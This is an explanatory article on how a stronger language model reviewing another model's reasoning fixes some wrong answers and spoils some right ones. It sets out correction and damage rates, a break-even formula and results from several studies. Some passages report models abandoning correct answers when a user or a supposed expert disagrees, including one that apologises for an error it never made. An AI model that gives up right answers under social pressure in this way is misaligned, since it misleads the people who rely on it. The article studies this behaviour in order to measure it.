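# Using a stronger reasoning model to review another model's chain of thought: corrected errors and new errors

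## What does it mean for one model to review another's reasoning?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answers questions by generating text. On problems that take several steps, it tends to do better if it writes out the steps before answering. These written steps are its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work at length in this way before answering, and in some of these models the user can switch the "thinking" on or off.

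Chains of thought contain mistakes, and a common response is to have a second model check them. The first model is called the generator, and the draft is its reasoning and answer as the second model sees them. The second model, called the reviewer, reads the draft and accepts, criticises or rewrites it.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reviews its own reasoning. A woman has invited 16 friends to a party and expects a quarter of them not to come, so she needs only 0.75 gift bags per invitation, at $2 a bag. The correct answer is 12 bags for $24. GPT-3.5's draft subtracts the four absent friends and then multiplies the remaining 12 by 0.75, which accounts for the absences twice and gives nine bags for $18. When the researchers prompted the model to look for problems in its answer, it corrected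 the result to 12 bags for $24. In many systems now, a different model, often a more capable one, reviews the reasoning.

### Who writes the final answer

In the simplest form of review, the reviewer only approves or rejects a draft. If it rejects the draft, the generator tries again, so the final answer is always the generator's own. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) compares its study with earlier ones, most of which use a form of review close to this. A reviewer that only approves or rejects cannot write a new mistake into the answer, but it can reject a correct draft, and the generator's next attempt may be wrong.

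A reviewer can also explain its objection and leave the repair to the generator. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested this on 100 olympiad mathematics problems, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as generator. The reviewer received the problem and the draft, and either accepted the draft or rejected it with a written critique. After a rejection, the generator received its own solution and the critique, and revised once. The generator could ignore bad advice, and often did. When Gemini reviewed its own work, it rejected 18 of the 52 correct drafts (false rejections), but the revision changed the answer in only three of those cases, each time to a wrong one.

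In the third arrangement, the reviewer writes the final answer itself. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested this on competitive programming problems with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5. Their prompt told the reviewer to look for bugs and missing edge cases, then output a complete program, either the original or an improved version, without running any code. Zhang and Shrestha use the same arrangement for mathematics, general knowledge, code and logical reasoning. Because no one checks the reviewer's answer, any misjudgement in it goes straight to the user. The reviewer may also ignore the draft and solve the problem from scratch, so a better final answer does not by itself show that the reviewer corrected anything. Ning, Li and Yu (2026) designed their experiments in *Revision or Re-Solving?* around this problem.

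### Noticing, finding and replacing

A successful correction seems to involve noticing that something is wrong, finding the step where it went wrong, and producing a correct replacement. The gift-bag example shows that the last can succeed even when the second fails. GPT-3.5's critique identified the mistake as the statement that the hostess needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is true and comes straight from the question. The actual error was applying the 0.75 to 12 guests instead of 16, which the critique did not mention. The new answer was still right, presumably because the model had redone the calculation.

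Noticing errors is still far from reliable. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) covers ten AI agents that carry out tasks through a computer's command line. The agents tried to check their own results almost every time. When a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time, but the checks caught only about 61% of the wrong solutions. Only about half of the solutions that passed were correct, so an agent's "no error found" was weak evidence.

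Finding the faulty step is harder than judging whether the whole draft is correct. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the error in a student's solution even when given a reference solution. Locating the error lets the reviewer keep the sound part of the work. In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained a model to label each step as correct or incorrect and to restart from the first incorrect one. Repeated rounds of this raised accuracy from 91.7% to 93.3% on GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, but only from 57.6% to 57.8% on a set of harder competition problems.

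A reviewer can also correctly reject a draft without having a better answer. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), one kind of check flagged a doubtful value without supplying the true one. Only 46% of the regenerated answers were right, because the model produced another value that it had never learned properly. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) treats this as a distinct failure, in which a check correctly flags the error but the new answer is also wrong. Changing one wrong answer to another is a miscorrection, and it is common. In Tanveer's experiment, 23 of the 59 rejections under self-review ended that way.

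A model that solves problems well may not judge solutions well. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to solve problems improved marginally at judging solutions, and some got worse, while explicit training in verification produced strong verifiers.

### History: self-correction in 2023 and 2024

The idea of having one model review another's reasoning grew out of an earlier hope that a model could correct itself. The studies of self-correction used models that are now several generations old, and their accuracy figures no longer describe what models can do. But most of the concepts above, and much of the case for using a second model, come from those studies.

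Researchers hoped that review would improve a model's answers because recognising an error is plausibly easier than avoiding it. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, give feedback on it and then rewrite it, for up to four rounds. The average improvement over seven tasks was about 20 points. Most of it came from tasks such as making dialogue more engaging or code more readable, where an answer can nearly always be better. In mathematics, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's score did not change. ChatGPT's feedback on its mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gains in mathematics exceeded five points when an outside source could identify wrong answers.

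Huang and colleagues noticed that some of the most impressive results on reasoning came from experiments that used the answer key to decide when to stop, so correct answers were never reviewed. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds of review, and GPT-4, on a smaller sample of the same questions, fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, a single round lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues attribute this drop to wrong options that look partly relevant, combined with a prompt that encourages the model to find fault and so choose a different answer.

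In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 changed a correct answer to a wrong one on review. The problem asks how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 first gave the correct answer, $75. On review, it correctly calculated that a pack of four lasts two days and so costs $2.50 a day, but then multiplied $2.50 by 15, the number of packs, instead of 30, the number of days. Its new answer was $37.50, and the response included an apology for the supposed mistake in the first answer.

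In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked whether models fail at finding errors or at correcting them. They collected 2,186 chains of thought from Google's PaLM 2 on tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, with the first logical error marked in each. Human annotators without special expertise marked the errors on four of the five tasks and agreed almost perfectly. The best of five models, GPT-4, gave the right location (or correctly reported no mistake) 52.87% of the time. The researchers also gave PaLM 2 the true location, and it discarded the marked step, sampled a different one and continued from there. This corrected 44% of the wrong answers on the shuffled-objects task, compared with 20% when the location was random. The other tasks showed smaller gains. Tyen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck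 was finding the mistake.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no convincing case, in general tasks, of a model correcting itself through prompting alone. Several apparent successes had relied on the correct answers or started from a needlessly weak first prompt. Self-correction did work when reliable feedback came from outside the model, for instance from running the code, or when developers had trained the model on large amounts of feedback. It also worked when an answer could be split into parts that were easy to check one by one, such as a list of politicians born in New York.

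### Why a stronger reviewer looked like the remedy

If a model can repair errors it cannot find, a stronger model could find them for it, and there was already direct evidence that this helps. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, studied models that fix their own failed programs, and replaced the models' explanations of the failures with those of a stronger model. The repairs improved every time. Human explanations did better still, raising the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed the tests from 33.3% to 52.6%. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, separated the decision to revise from the revision itself. Small models trained to revise their work improved considerably when GPT-4 decided which drafts needed revising, but struggled when a small model did.

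Zhang and Shrestha also point to the human precedents of peer review, code review and second medical opinions, which all seek an independent judgment. A different model might catch errors that the generator tends to miss, and a stronger one should miss fewer errors itself.

The older evidence doesn't show how a strong reviewer affects correct drafts, though. Olausson and colleagues tried to repair only programs that had failed their tests, and found that better feedback fixes more of them. The effect on correct drafts has become a more pressing question as models have got better at flagging possible errors. In Tanveer's self-review condition, Gemini rejected 85% of its wrong drafts, which hardly fits the older view that a model cannot notice its own errors. But it also rejected so many correct drafts that there was no significant gain in accuracy.

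"Stronger" can mean three things. The reviewer may be more accurate when it answers alone. Zhang and Shrestha use the word this way and rank their models separately in each domain, so a model may be the stronger of a pair in mathematics and the weaker in code. "Stronger" can also mean that the reviewer reasons for longer, with thinking switched on or a higher effort setting. Finally, it can mean a newer or larger model, which is often the only evidence of strength a buyer has.

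Two models can match in one of these senses and differ in another. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B both have about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size), but Qwen is nearly 40 points more accurate on Zhang and Shrestha's mathematics problems. Xiang and colleagues ran both of their coding agents at high reasoning effort, and Claude alone passed 91.4% of the tasks while Codex alone passed 71.6%. A finding about one kind of strength therefore may not apply to another. For example, Zhang and Shrestha's main experiments had thinking switched off, so they are at best indirect evidence about reviewers that reason at length.

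### What an average leaves out

Most studies report the effect of review as a change in average accuracy. That change is the share of drafts the review corrected minus the share it made wrong, so it does not show how large either share was. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Claude's review of Codex's programs raised the number that passed from 83 to 104 out of 116, a gain of 18.1 percentage points. The review repaired 26 programs and broke five that had worked. When Claude reviewed its own programs, the total stayed at 106 because it fixed three programs and broke three others.

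The average also depends on how accurate the generator was before review. Tyen and colleagues calculated this for the shuffled-objects task, where their procedure repaired 44% of wrong answers and spoiled about 7% of right ones. It would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. The exact figures are uncertain because the 7% rests on three chains out of 45. The pattern would hold for any reviewer that spoils a fixed share of right answers, since a better generator leaves fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil.

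## How are corrections and new errors counted?

To separate corrections from new errors, researchers grade every answer before and after review. An answer can stay right, stay wrong, change from wrong to right (a correction), or change from right to wrong (a new error). In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted these four outcomes for models that reconsidered their own answers. The table gives the counts for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages.

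| | Right after review | Wrong after review | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft was right | 2,762 | 159 | 2,921 |
| Draft was wrong | 122 | 227 | 349 |

The draft accuracy, a, is the share of drafts that are correct before review (here 2,921 of 3,270, or 89.3%). The correction rate, r, is the share of wrong drafts that are correct after review (122 of 349, or 35.0%). The damage rate, d, is the share of correct drafts that are wrong after review (159 of 2,921, or 5.4%). Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, call the correction and damage rates beneficial and harmful revision, and *Correction and Corruption* (2026) cites parallel work that calls them the "error correction rate" and "error introduction rate".

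### The break-even condition

Wrong drafts make up a share 1 − a of the total. Review fixes a share r of them, which adds (1 − a)r to accuracy. Right drafts make up the share a, and review spoils a share d of them, which takes away ad. So:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ad

For Llama-3.1-70B, the corrections added 3.73 percentage points and the damage removed 4.86, a net loss of 1.13. Accuracy stays the same when the two terms are equal, which means that:

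r/d = a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the ratio of right drafts to wrong ones. It is 4 when 80% of the drafts are right, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. If 90% of the drafts are right, the reviewer must therefore be nine times as likely to fix a wrong draft as to spoil a right one just to keep accuracy unchanged.

Suppose that 95% of 1,000 drafts are right and the reviewer fixes 25 of the 50 wrong ones. Review lowers accuracy if the reviewer also makes more than 25 of the 950 right drafts wrong, a damage rate of about 2.6%.

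Few models come close to such ratios when pressed to change their answers. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) had five models answer 1,989 yes/no questions in medicine, science and law, then told each model that a specialist assistant disagreed, without giving a reason. All five changed their wrong answers more readily than their right ones but still lost 1.9 to 16.1 points of accuracy. In the main experiment and a smaller one with newer models, most of the proprietary models were only 1.1 to 2.9 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, and they needed ratios of roughly five to nine to avoid losing accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8, in the smaller experiment, was the only model to exceed the ratio it needed.

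The condition is easy to meet when most drafts are wrong. In Zhang's figures for the GSM8K word problems, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B had a correction rate of 35.0%, the same as the 70B model on BoolQ, and a damage rate of 19.1%, more than three times the 70B model's. Accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because only 17.4% of the drafts were right.

The formula is exact for a given set of results, but it predicts results with another generator less accurately. Qu and colleagues point out that the two rates come from questions of different difficulty, since the questions that a model first gets wrong are probably harder. A better generator changes both groups by solving the easier questions that the previous one got wrong, and the remaining errors may be harder to fix.

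The formula also gives corrections and new errors equal weight. For cases where they matter unequally, Zhang suggests weighting each new error λ times as heavily as a correction, which changes the required ratio to λa/(1 − a). For a hospital that considers a new error three times as serious as an uncorrected one, the required ratio would be three times as high. Zhang's experiments use equal weights.

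### Two reviewers with the same score

*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) gives an example in which a model's own accuracy does not show how well it reviews. Anthropic's Haiku-5-5 answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with short justifications and got 786 right. Haiku-4-5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which had each answered 803 of the same questions correctly on their own, then reviewed these drafts and wrote the final answers.

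| | Haiku-4-5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right when answering alone | 803 | 803 |
| Fixed, of 214 wrong drafts | 98 | 93 |
| Spoiled, of 786 right drafts | 122 | 66 |
| Correction rate, r | 45.8% | 43.5% |
| Damage rate, d | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| r/d (break-even: 3.7) | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Right after review | 762 | 813 |

Haiku-4-5 corrected slightly more errors than GPT-5.4-mini, but its review left the answers less accurate than the drafts. GPT-5.4-mini finished 51 answers ahead because it changed 56 fewer correct answers to wrong ones. Its reviewed answers were also more accurate than those either model had produced alone.

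The break-even draft accuracy is r/(r + d), and above it a reviewer introduces more errors than it corrects. It is about 75% for Haiku-4-5 and 84% for GPT-5.4-mini, if their rates stay the same as draft accuracy changes. Both reviewers would therefore have lowered the number of correct answers if the drafts had been 90% accurate. GPT-5.4-mini made 93 corrections and 66 new errors here, so its review would also not have been worthwhile if a new error counted for more than about 1.4 times as much as a correction.

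The damage rates may be higher than on an ordinary mix of questions because the selection favours questions on which models disagree. An earlier study chose the questions from those that 10% to 85% of a panel of 79 models answered correctly.

### A share of what?

Papers often report "the repair rate" or "the harm rate" without making the denominator clear, and the choice of denominator can change how two reviewers compare. Tanveer classified the outcome of every rejection, so the same results can be expressed as shares of different totals. In that experiment, Gemini and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b each reviewed the same 100 draft olympiad solutions by Gemini, 52 of which were correct. Gemini's self-review led to nine wrong answers being corrected and three correct answers becoming wrong. Review by gpt-oss-20b led to 12 corrections and no new errors.

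| Share of | Self-review: fixed | Self-review: spoiled | gpt-oss-20b: fixed | gpt-oss-20b: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 problems | 9% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| The 48 wrong or 52 right drafts | 19% | 6% | 25% | 0% |
| Rejections (59 and 28) | 15% | 5% | 43% | 0% |

Reviews by gpt-oss-20b led to a third more repairs of wrong drafts than self-review. The share of rejections that ended in a repair was almost three times as high, because gpt-oss-20b rejected fewer than half as many drafts. This share helps someone decide how seriously to take an objection, but it does not show how many errors the reviewer missed, because a reviewer that rejects only one draft in a thousand scores 100% if that draft is repaired.

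A related problem is that the share of changes that are harmful depends on the model's initial accuracy. If 85% of a model's answers were right and it picked answers to change at random, about 85% of the changes would be harmful. In Tang and Lin's main experiment, 70.1% of the answers that models changed under expert disagreement went from right to wrong, but that figure by itself doesn't show that the models were more likely to change right answers than wrong ones.

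The rejections are still informative as an intermediate step. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* shows how to calculate correction and damage rates for systems that try again only after a check flags an error. The correction rate is the share of wrong drafts that the check flags, multiplied by the share of those flagged drafts that the new attempt corrects. The damage rate is the share of right drafts that the check flags by mistake (the false rejections), multiplied by the share of those that the new attempt makes wrong.

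In Tanveer's experiment, self-review flagged 85% of the wrong drafts, but only 22% of those ended up right, for a correction rate of 19%. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 56% and 44%, for a correction rate of 25%. Self-review also wrongly rejected 35% of the right drafts, but its damage rate was only 6% because the generator kept its answer in 15 of those 18 cases. If the generator had abandoned all 18 right answers, the number of right answers would have fallen from 52 to 43, even with the nine repairs. The damage rate therefore depends on the generator, reviewer and rules together, and the same reviewer could do much more harm if it wrote the final answers.

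### Changes that the totals hide

A miscorrection replaces one wrong answer with another, so it doesn't change accuracy. Bui and Mai give an example from a second experiment, in which a model calculated statistics from tables of forecasts. The correct average error in one table was 4, but the draft said 5. One reviewer changed it to 4, another kept the 5, and a third changed it to 1. The last two answers are both marked wrong, although the third reviewer changed the draft and the second did not.

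In Tanveer's experiment, miscorrections made up about two thirds of all the answers changed under self-review. A user who saw only that the reviewer had objected and the generator had produced a new answer would have had little reason to trust the new one. Miscorrections can't occur on yes/no questions, because any change to a wrong answer makes it right. The correction rates in Zhang's BoolQ results and in Tang and Lin's experiment may therefore be higher than they would be on open questions, where a model has to find the right answer among many.

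In Bui and Mai's forecasting experiment, 154 of the drafts on 512 held-out tables were right, and two reviewers each raised this to 168. One corrected 79 wrong drafts and made 65 right ones wrong, while the other corrected 49 and made 35 wrong. Both had a net gain of 14, but the first overturned nearly twice as many right answers.

Some studies instead combine the two rates into a single score. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) uses tests in which a user suggests the right option to a model that was wrong, or a wrong option to a model that was right. The score is the percentage of right suggestions the model accepts minus the percentage of wrong ones it accepts. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 59.0% of the right suggestions and 4.7% of the wrong ones, for a score of 54.3. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored almost the same, 52.2, but accepted 99.8% of the right suggestions and 47.6% of the wrong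 ones. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, accepted every suggestion and scored zero. The paper says that the two separate rates remain essential.

Subtracting the damage rate d from the correction rate r gives the two rates equal weight, which matches their effect on accuracy only when half of the drafts are right. If 90% of the drafts were right, a reviewer with Gemini's rates in this test would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, and one with Haiku's would lower it by 33. The score can also have the wrong sign. The forecasting reviewer that fixed 79 drafts had a correction rate of 22% and a damage rate of 42%, so its score would be about −20, but it raised accuracy by 2.7 points because 70% of the drafts were wrong.

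### Changes that would have happened anyway

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a second attempt at a question can give a different answer even without a review. Without a control, such changes look like effects of the review.

*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models questions about computer-generated images of geometric and physical scenes, then asked again, sometimes showing them other models' answers and sometimes showing nothing new. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave up 12.6% of its right answers after seeing other models' answers and 12.8% after seeing nothing new, so the other answers had no measurable effect on how often it gave up right answers. Claude Opus 5 gave up 6.0% after seeing the other answers and none after seeing nothing new, so the other answers accounted for all of its losses. Without the comparison to seeing nothing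 new, Sol would have appeared twice as easy to mislead as Opus.

Corrections need the same adjustment. Sol fixed 28.1% of its wrong answers after seeing other models' answers and 4.7% without seeing them, so the other answers account for only about 23.5 percentage points. Tang and Lin included a similar condition, in which the model reconsiders its answer without being told of any disagreement. Tanveer did not test the generator on a second attempt without a critique, so some of the repairs may be due more to the extra attempt than to the reviewer.

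Zhang and Shrestha had each model always choose the most likely continuation, so it gave one fixed answer per question. This let them split each of the four outcomes by whether the reviewer would have been right working alone. The eight groups show which corrections the reviewer could have made without a draft. Ning and colleagues also control for the effect of the review prompt by giving the reviewer a draft with no real content.

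Formatting can also produce false corrections. A program usually has to find the final answer in the model's text, and it typically scores the answer as wrong if it finds none. If the model states the same answer more clearly the second time, this counts as a correction even though the reasoning has not improved. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) studied small and mid-sized models that revised their own answers, and attributes almost all of the swing between apparent benefit and apparent harm to formatting. Among answers that the program could read both times, the change was small and stable. Formatting may also explain Zhang's large gain for Llama-3.1-8B, since its starting score of 17.4% is unusually low for that model on school word problems.

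The counts also depend on how a study treats unreadable reviews. In Zhang's checks, an unreadable revision counts as a wrong answer, which raises the damage rate if the draft was right. Zhang and Shrestha revert to the draft, so an unreadable review can neither correct an error nor introduce one.

### How many changes are enough?

A difference of a few answers may be due to chance. The usual check is McNemar's test, which compares two sets of results on the same questions and uses only the questions answered correctly in one set and incorrectly in the other. *ARGORA* (2026) explains that the other questions, which stay right or stay wrong, give some information about difficulty but don't show whether the method tends to help or harm.

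*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 problems. Two methods are both right on seven and both wrong on four. On the other nine, the new method fixes eight of the other method's errors and introduces one. If the new method were equally likely to fix or break an answer, these nine results would behave like tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to one, in either direction, would be 20 in 512, or 3.9%. This is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 5%. *ARGORA* uses a one-sided version that counts only splits in favour of the method, which would halve the p-value here. The two-sided version is safer because review can also make answers worse.

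A reviewer breaks even when it fixes as many answers as it breaks, and McNemar's test is used to check whether its distance from that point could be chance. In Tanveer's experiment, each reviewer changed whether the answer was right on 12 problems. The gpt-oss-20b reviewer fixed all 12 (p = 0.0005). Self-review fixed 9 and broke 3 (p = 0.146), so its six-point gain is not statistically significant.

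For Bui and Mai's two reviewers, the test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for GPT-5.4-mini's gain (93 fixes against 66 breaks) and 0.12 for Haiku-4-5's loss (98 against 122). The evidence for a difference between the two reviewers is stronger. Their final answers can differ in correctness on at most 379 questions, the sum of all their fixes and breaks. Even if they differed on all 379, GPT-5.4-mini's lead of 51 correct answers would have a p-value of about 0.01, and the p-value would be smaller if the two reviewers changed some of the same drafts. But Bui and Mai chose this pair as an illustration, so this p-value somewhat overstates the evidence.

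A reviewer that damages no correct drafts in a test may still have a damage rate above zero, especially if the test is small. If the true rate is d, the chance of seeing no damage in n correct drafts is (1 − d)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when d is about 3/n, so 3/n is a rough upper limit on the damage rate, at 95% confidence, when no damage is observed. This result is known as the rule of three.

With gpt-oss-20b as reviewer, none of the 52 right drafts became wrong, but the true damage rate could still be as high as 3/52, or nearly 6%. Under self-review, three of the 52 became wrong, which equals that upper limit. Tanveer's data show clearly that gpt-oss-20b made fewer false rejections than self-review (one against 18), but not that it did less damage. The 6% limit may be too low, because 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were empty or unreadable and counted as acceptances. If those were spread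 evenly, only about 44 right drafts received a real review, and the limit rises to 7%.

In the earlier example, 95% of drafts were accurate and review had to keep the damage rate below 2.6%. To rule out a net loss there, a test would need about 115 correct drafts and would have to find that review made none of them wrong. Many tests of review are too small to show whether it causes a net loss when the generator is already good.

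### Answers and steps

All of these counts concern the final answer. A reviewer may also change the steps, and the steps and the answer do not always get better or worse together. When GPT-3.5 reviewed its gift-bag calculation, it called a true statement an error but still reached the right total. An answer-level count records a correction, while a step-level count would also record the mistaken criticism. A reviewer could also have correctly applied the 0.75 to all 16 guests and then multiplied by the wrong price. An answer-level count would miss the repaired step.

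In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators read solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They judged the final answer and separately looked for the first step that stated something false. They marked that step even if the model later corrected the mistake or the mistake did not affect the answer. They did not count a missing derivation as an error in itself. A chain of thought with a marked step might count as flawless under other rules.

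Right answers with faulty steps are common enough to matter. *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning about a supplied text, reports that 49.5% of the chains of thought with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. In some, the model relied on a remembered fact instead of the text, and the fact happened to match the expected answer. In others, the model noticed the problem and adjusted its conclusion without correcting the earlier mistake. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports that 19.8% of right answers had a flawed step behind them when it selected training examples for a question-answering system by their final answers alone. The two percentages have different denominators, so comparing them doesn't show which system reasons better.

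The usual definition of damage does not cover a review that replaces a sound step with a false one but keeps the answer. Such a review may still mislead a student learning the method or a doctor who relies on the stated reasons. Most experiments still count answers because a program can compare them with a key. Counting steps requires either human annotators, who are expensive, or another model, as in *PRO-Step*, and that model's errors then affect the count.

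## How often do stronger reviewers fix wrong answers and spoil right ones?

Two studies from 2026 counted corrections and new errors when the reviewer wrote the final answer. Zhang and Shrestha tested small and mid-sized open models on thousands of questions, and Xiang and colleagues tested two commercial coding agents on 116 programming problems. In both studies, stronger reviewers fixed more answers than they spoiled, but they corrected about 22% of wrong drafts in the first and 79% in the second. Much of that difference comes from which drafts were wrong and whether the reviewer could have solved those problems itself.

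### Forty-eight pairs of open models

Zhang and Shrestha used 12 models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Seed-Coder families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 2,500 competition mathematics problems, 2,500 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, 832 Python programming tasks and 901 reasoning questions, most of them about logic. A program graded every answer by checking whether mathematical expressions were equivalent, comparing option letters or running code against tests.

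In each of these four domains, the researchers sorted the models into strong, middle and weak tiers and chose 12 pairs that covered every combination of tiers. The accuracy gap within a pair ranged from 0.5 to 39.6 points. Each pair ran in both directions, with each model reviewing the other, for 96 directions in all.

The reviewer received the question and the generator's full response, with a note that the proposed solution might be correct or incorrect. It was told to check the solution's reasoning and final answer, keep the solution if it was correct, repair it if it was faulty, and write out a complete solution in either case. Thinking was turned off for the models that have it.

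The table gives the share of questions with each of the eight possible outcomes, with the four domains weighted equally.

| Generator alone | Reviewer alone | After review | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1.8% | 2.5% |
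| Wrong | Right | Right | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9.8% | 6.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 29.1% | 30.6% |

In these figures, 49.9% of the drafts the stronger model reviewed were right (the first four rows). It spoiled 1.9 + 1.8 = 3.7% of all drafts, so the damage rate is 3.7 / 49.9 = 7.4%. The other 50.2% of drafts were wrong. It fixed 8.4 + 2.9 = 11.3% of all drafts, so the correction rate is 11.3 / 50.2 = 22.5%. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.) The same calculation for weaker reviewers gives a correction rate of 7.1% and a damage rate of 7.3%.

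Stronger reviewers corrected about three times the share of wrong drafts that weaker reviewers did, but both spoiled the same share of right ones. On average, review by the stronger model raised accuracy by 7.6 points, while review by the weaker model lowered it by 1.6.

### The reviewers did not see the same drafts

The two correction rates are not quite comparable, because the stronger reviewers read the weaker models' drafts and the weaker reviewers read the stronger models' drafts. The stronger models' errors are more often on questions that neither model can answer. On their own, the stronger reviewers could solve 36% of the wrongly answered questions they reviewed, while the weaker reviewers could solve 19% of theirs. The threefold difference in correction rates reflects this difference in the questions as well as any greater skill in finding faults.

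The equal damage rates are also partly a coincidence. When both models had solved the question alone, stronger and weaker reviewers each spoiled about 4.5% of the right drafts. When only the generator had solved it, stronger reviewers spoiled an average of 24% of the right drafts and weaker reviewers 15%. But such drafts made up only 15% of the right drafts that stronger reviewers saw, compared with 30% for weaker reviewers, so the overall rates were the same.

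A stronger reviewer was more likely than a weaker one to overrule a right answer that it could not have reached itself. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, especially on the multiple-choice questions, and a capable reviewer would have had grounds to object to the poor reasoning behind them. The grading programs checked only the final answers, so their scores did not distinguish lucky guesses from sound solutions.

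### Differences between pairs and domains

Results varied widely around the averages. Review by the stronger model significantly improved the drafts in 42 of 48 directions, made no clear difference in five and made them worse in one. Review by the weaker model improved them in eight, made no clear difference in 18 and made them worse in 22.

The largest gain was in mathematics, where Qwen3-8B's review raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 33.2 points from 40.9%. Since 59.1% of the drafts were wrong, Qwen must have corrected at least 56% of them, and more if it also spoiled any right ones. The largest loss was in code, where review by the smaller Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 12 points. Only 42.4% of Qwen's programs were right before the review, so the reviewer must have spoiled at least 28% of those.

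When the two models were closely matched, whether review helped depended more on how often the reviewer spoiled right answers than on how often it fixed wrong ones. In 26 pairings, a weaker model reviewed one that was less than 8 points better. Review significantly improved on the drafts in seven of these pairings and significantly worsened them in another seven. The helpful and harmful reviewers were about equally likely to replace a wrong draft with their own right answer (23% and 25% of the time). But when only the generator had been right, the helpful reviewers left the answer right 92% of the time and the harmful ones 72%.

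The rates also vary by domain:

| Domain | Stronger reviews: drafts right | Correction rate | Damage rate | Weaker reviews: drafts right | Correction rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.8% | 26.9% | 2.9% | 70.6% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Knowledge | 50.6% | 27.7% | 9.1% | 61.4% | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| Code | 34.6% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 40.7% | 4.2% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning | 58.6% | 31.7% | 8.7% | 69.4% | 11.1% | 6.5% |

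Stronger reviewers fixed a larger share of wrong answers than weaker reviewers did in every domain, but in knowledge and reasoning they also spoiled a larger share of right ones. Mathematics was the safest domain and code was the worst. In code, the share of right programs that even the stronger reviewers spoiled was slightly larger than the share of wrong programs they fixed. They still raised accuracy by 2.7 points, because about two thirds of the programs were wrong before review.

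### What these rates would do to better drafts

About half of the drafts in this study were right, which favours review. If a reviewer with the same average rates received 1,000 drafts, 900 of them right, it would fix about 22 of the 100 wrong drafts and spoil about 67 of the right ones, lowering accuracy from 90% to roughly 85.6%. At these rates, review lowers accuracy when more than about 75% of the drafts are right. With the rates for mathematics alone, the reviewer would fix 27 of the same 1,000 drafts and spoil 26, leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

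*RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about contracts, then audits and repairs its own answers. The first version of the repair step fixed 20.9% of the wrong answers and spoiled 5.3% of the right ones. Because 80.25% of the answers were right before repair, the two effects nearly cancelled, and accuracy ended at 80.12%. On a second set of contracts, the rates were lower, at 16.6% and 4.4%, and the effects again nearly cancelled.

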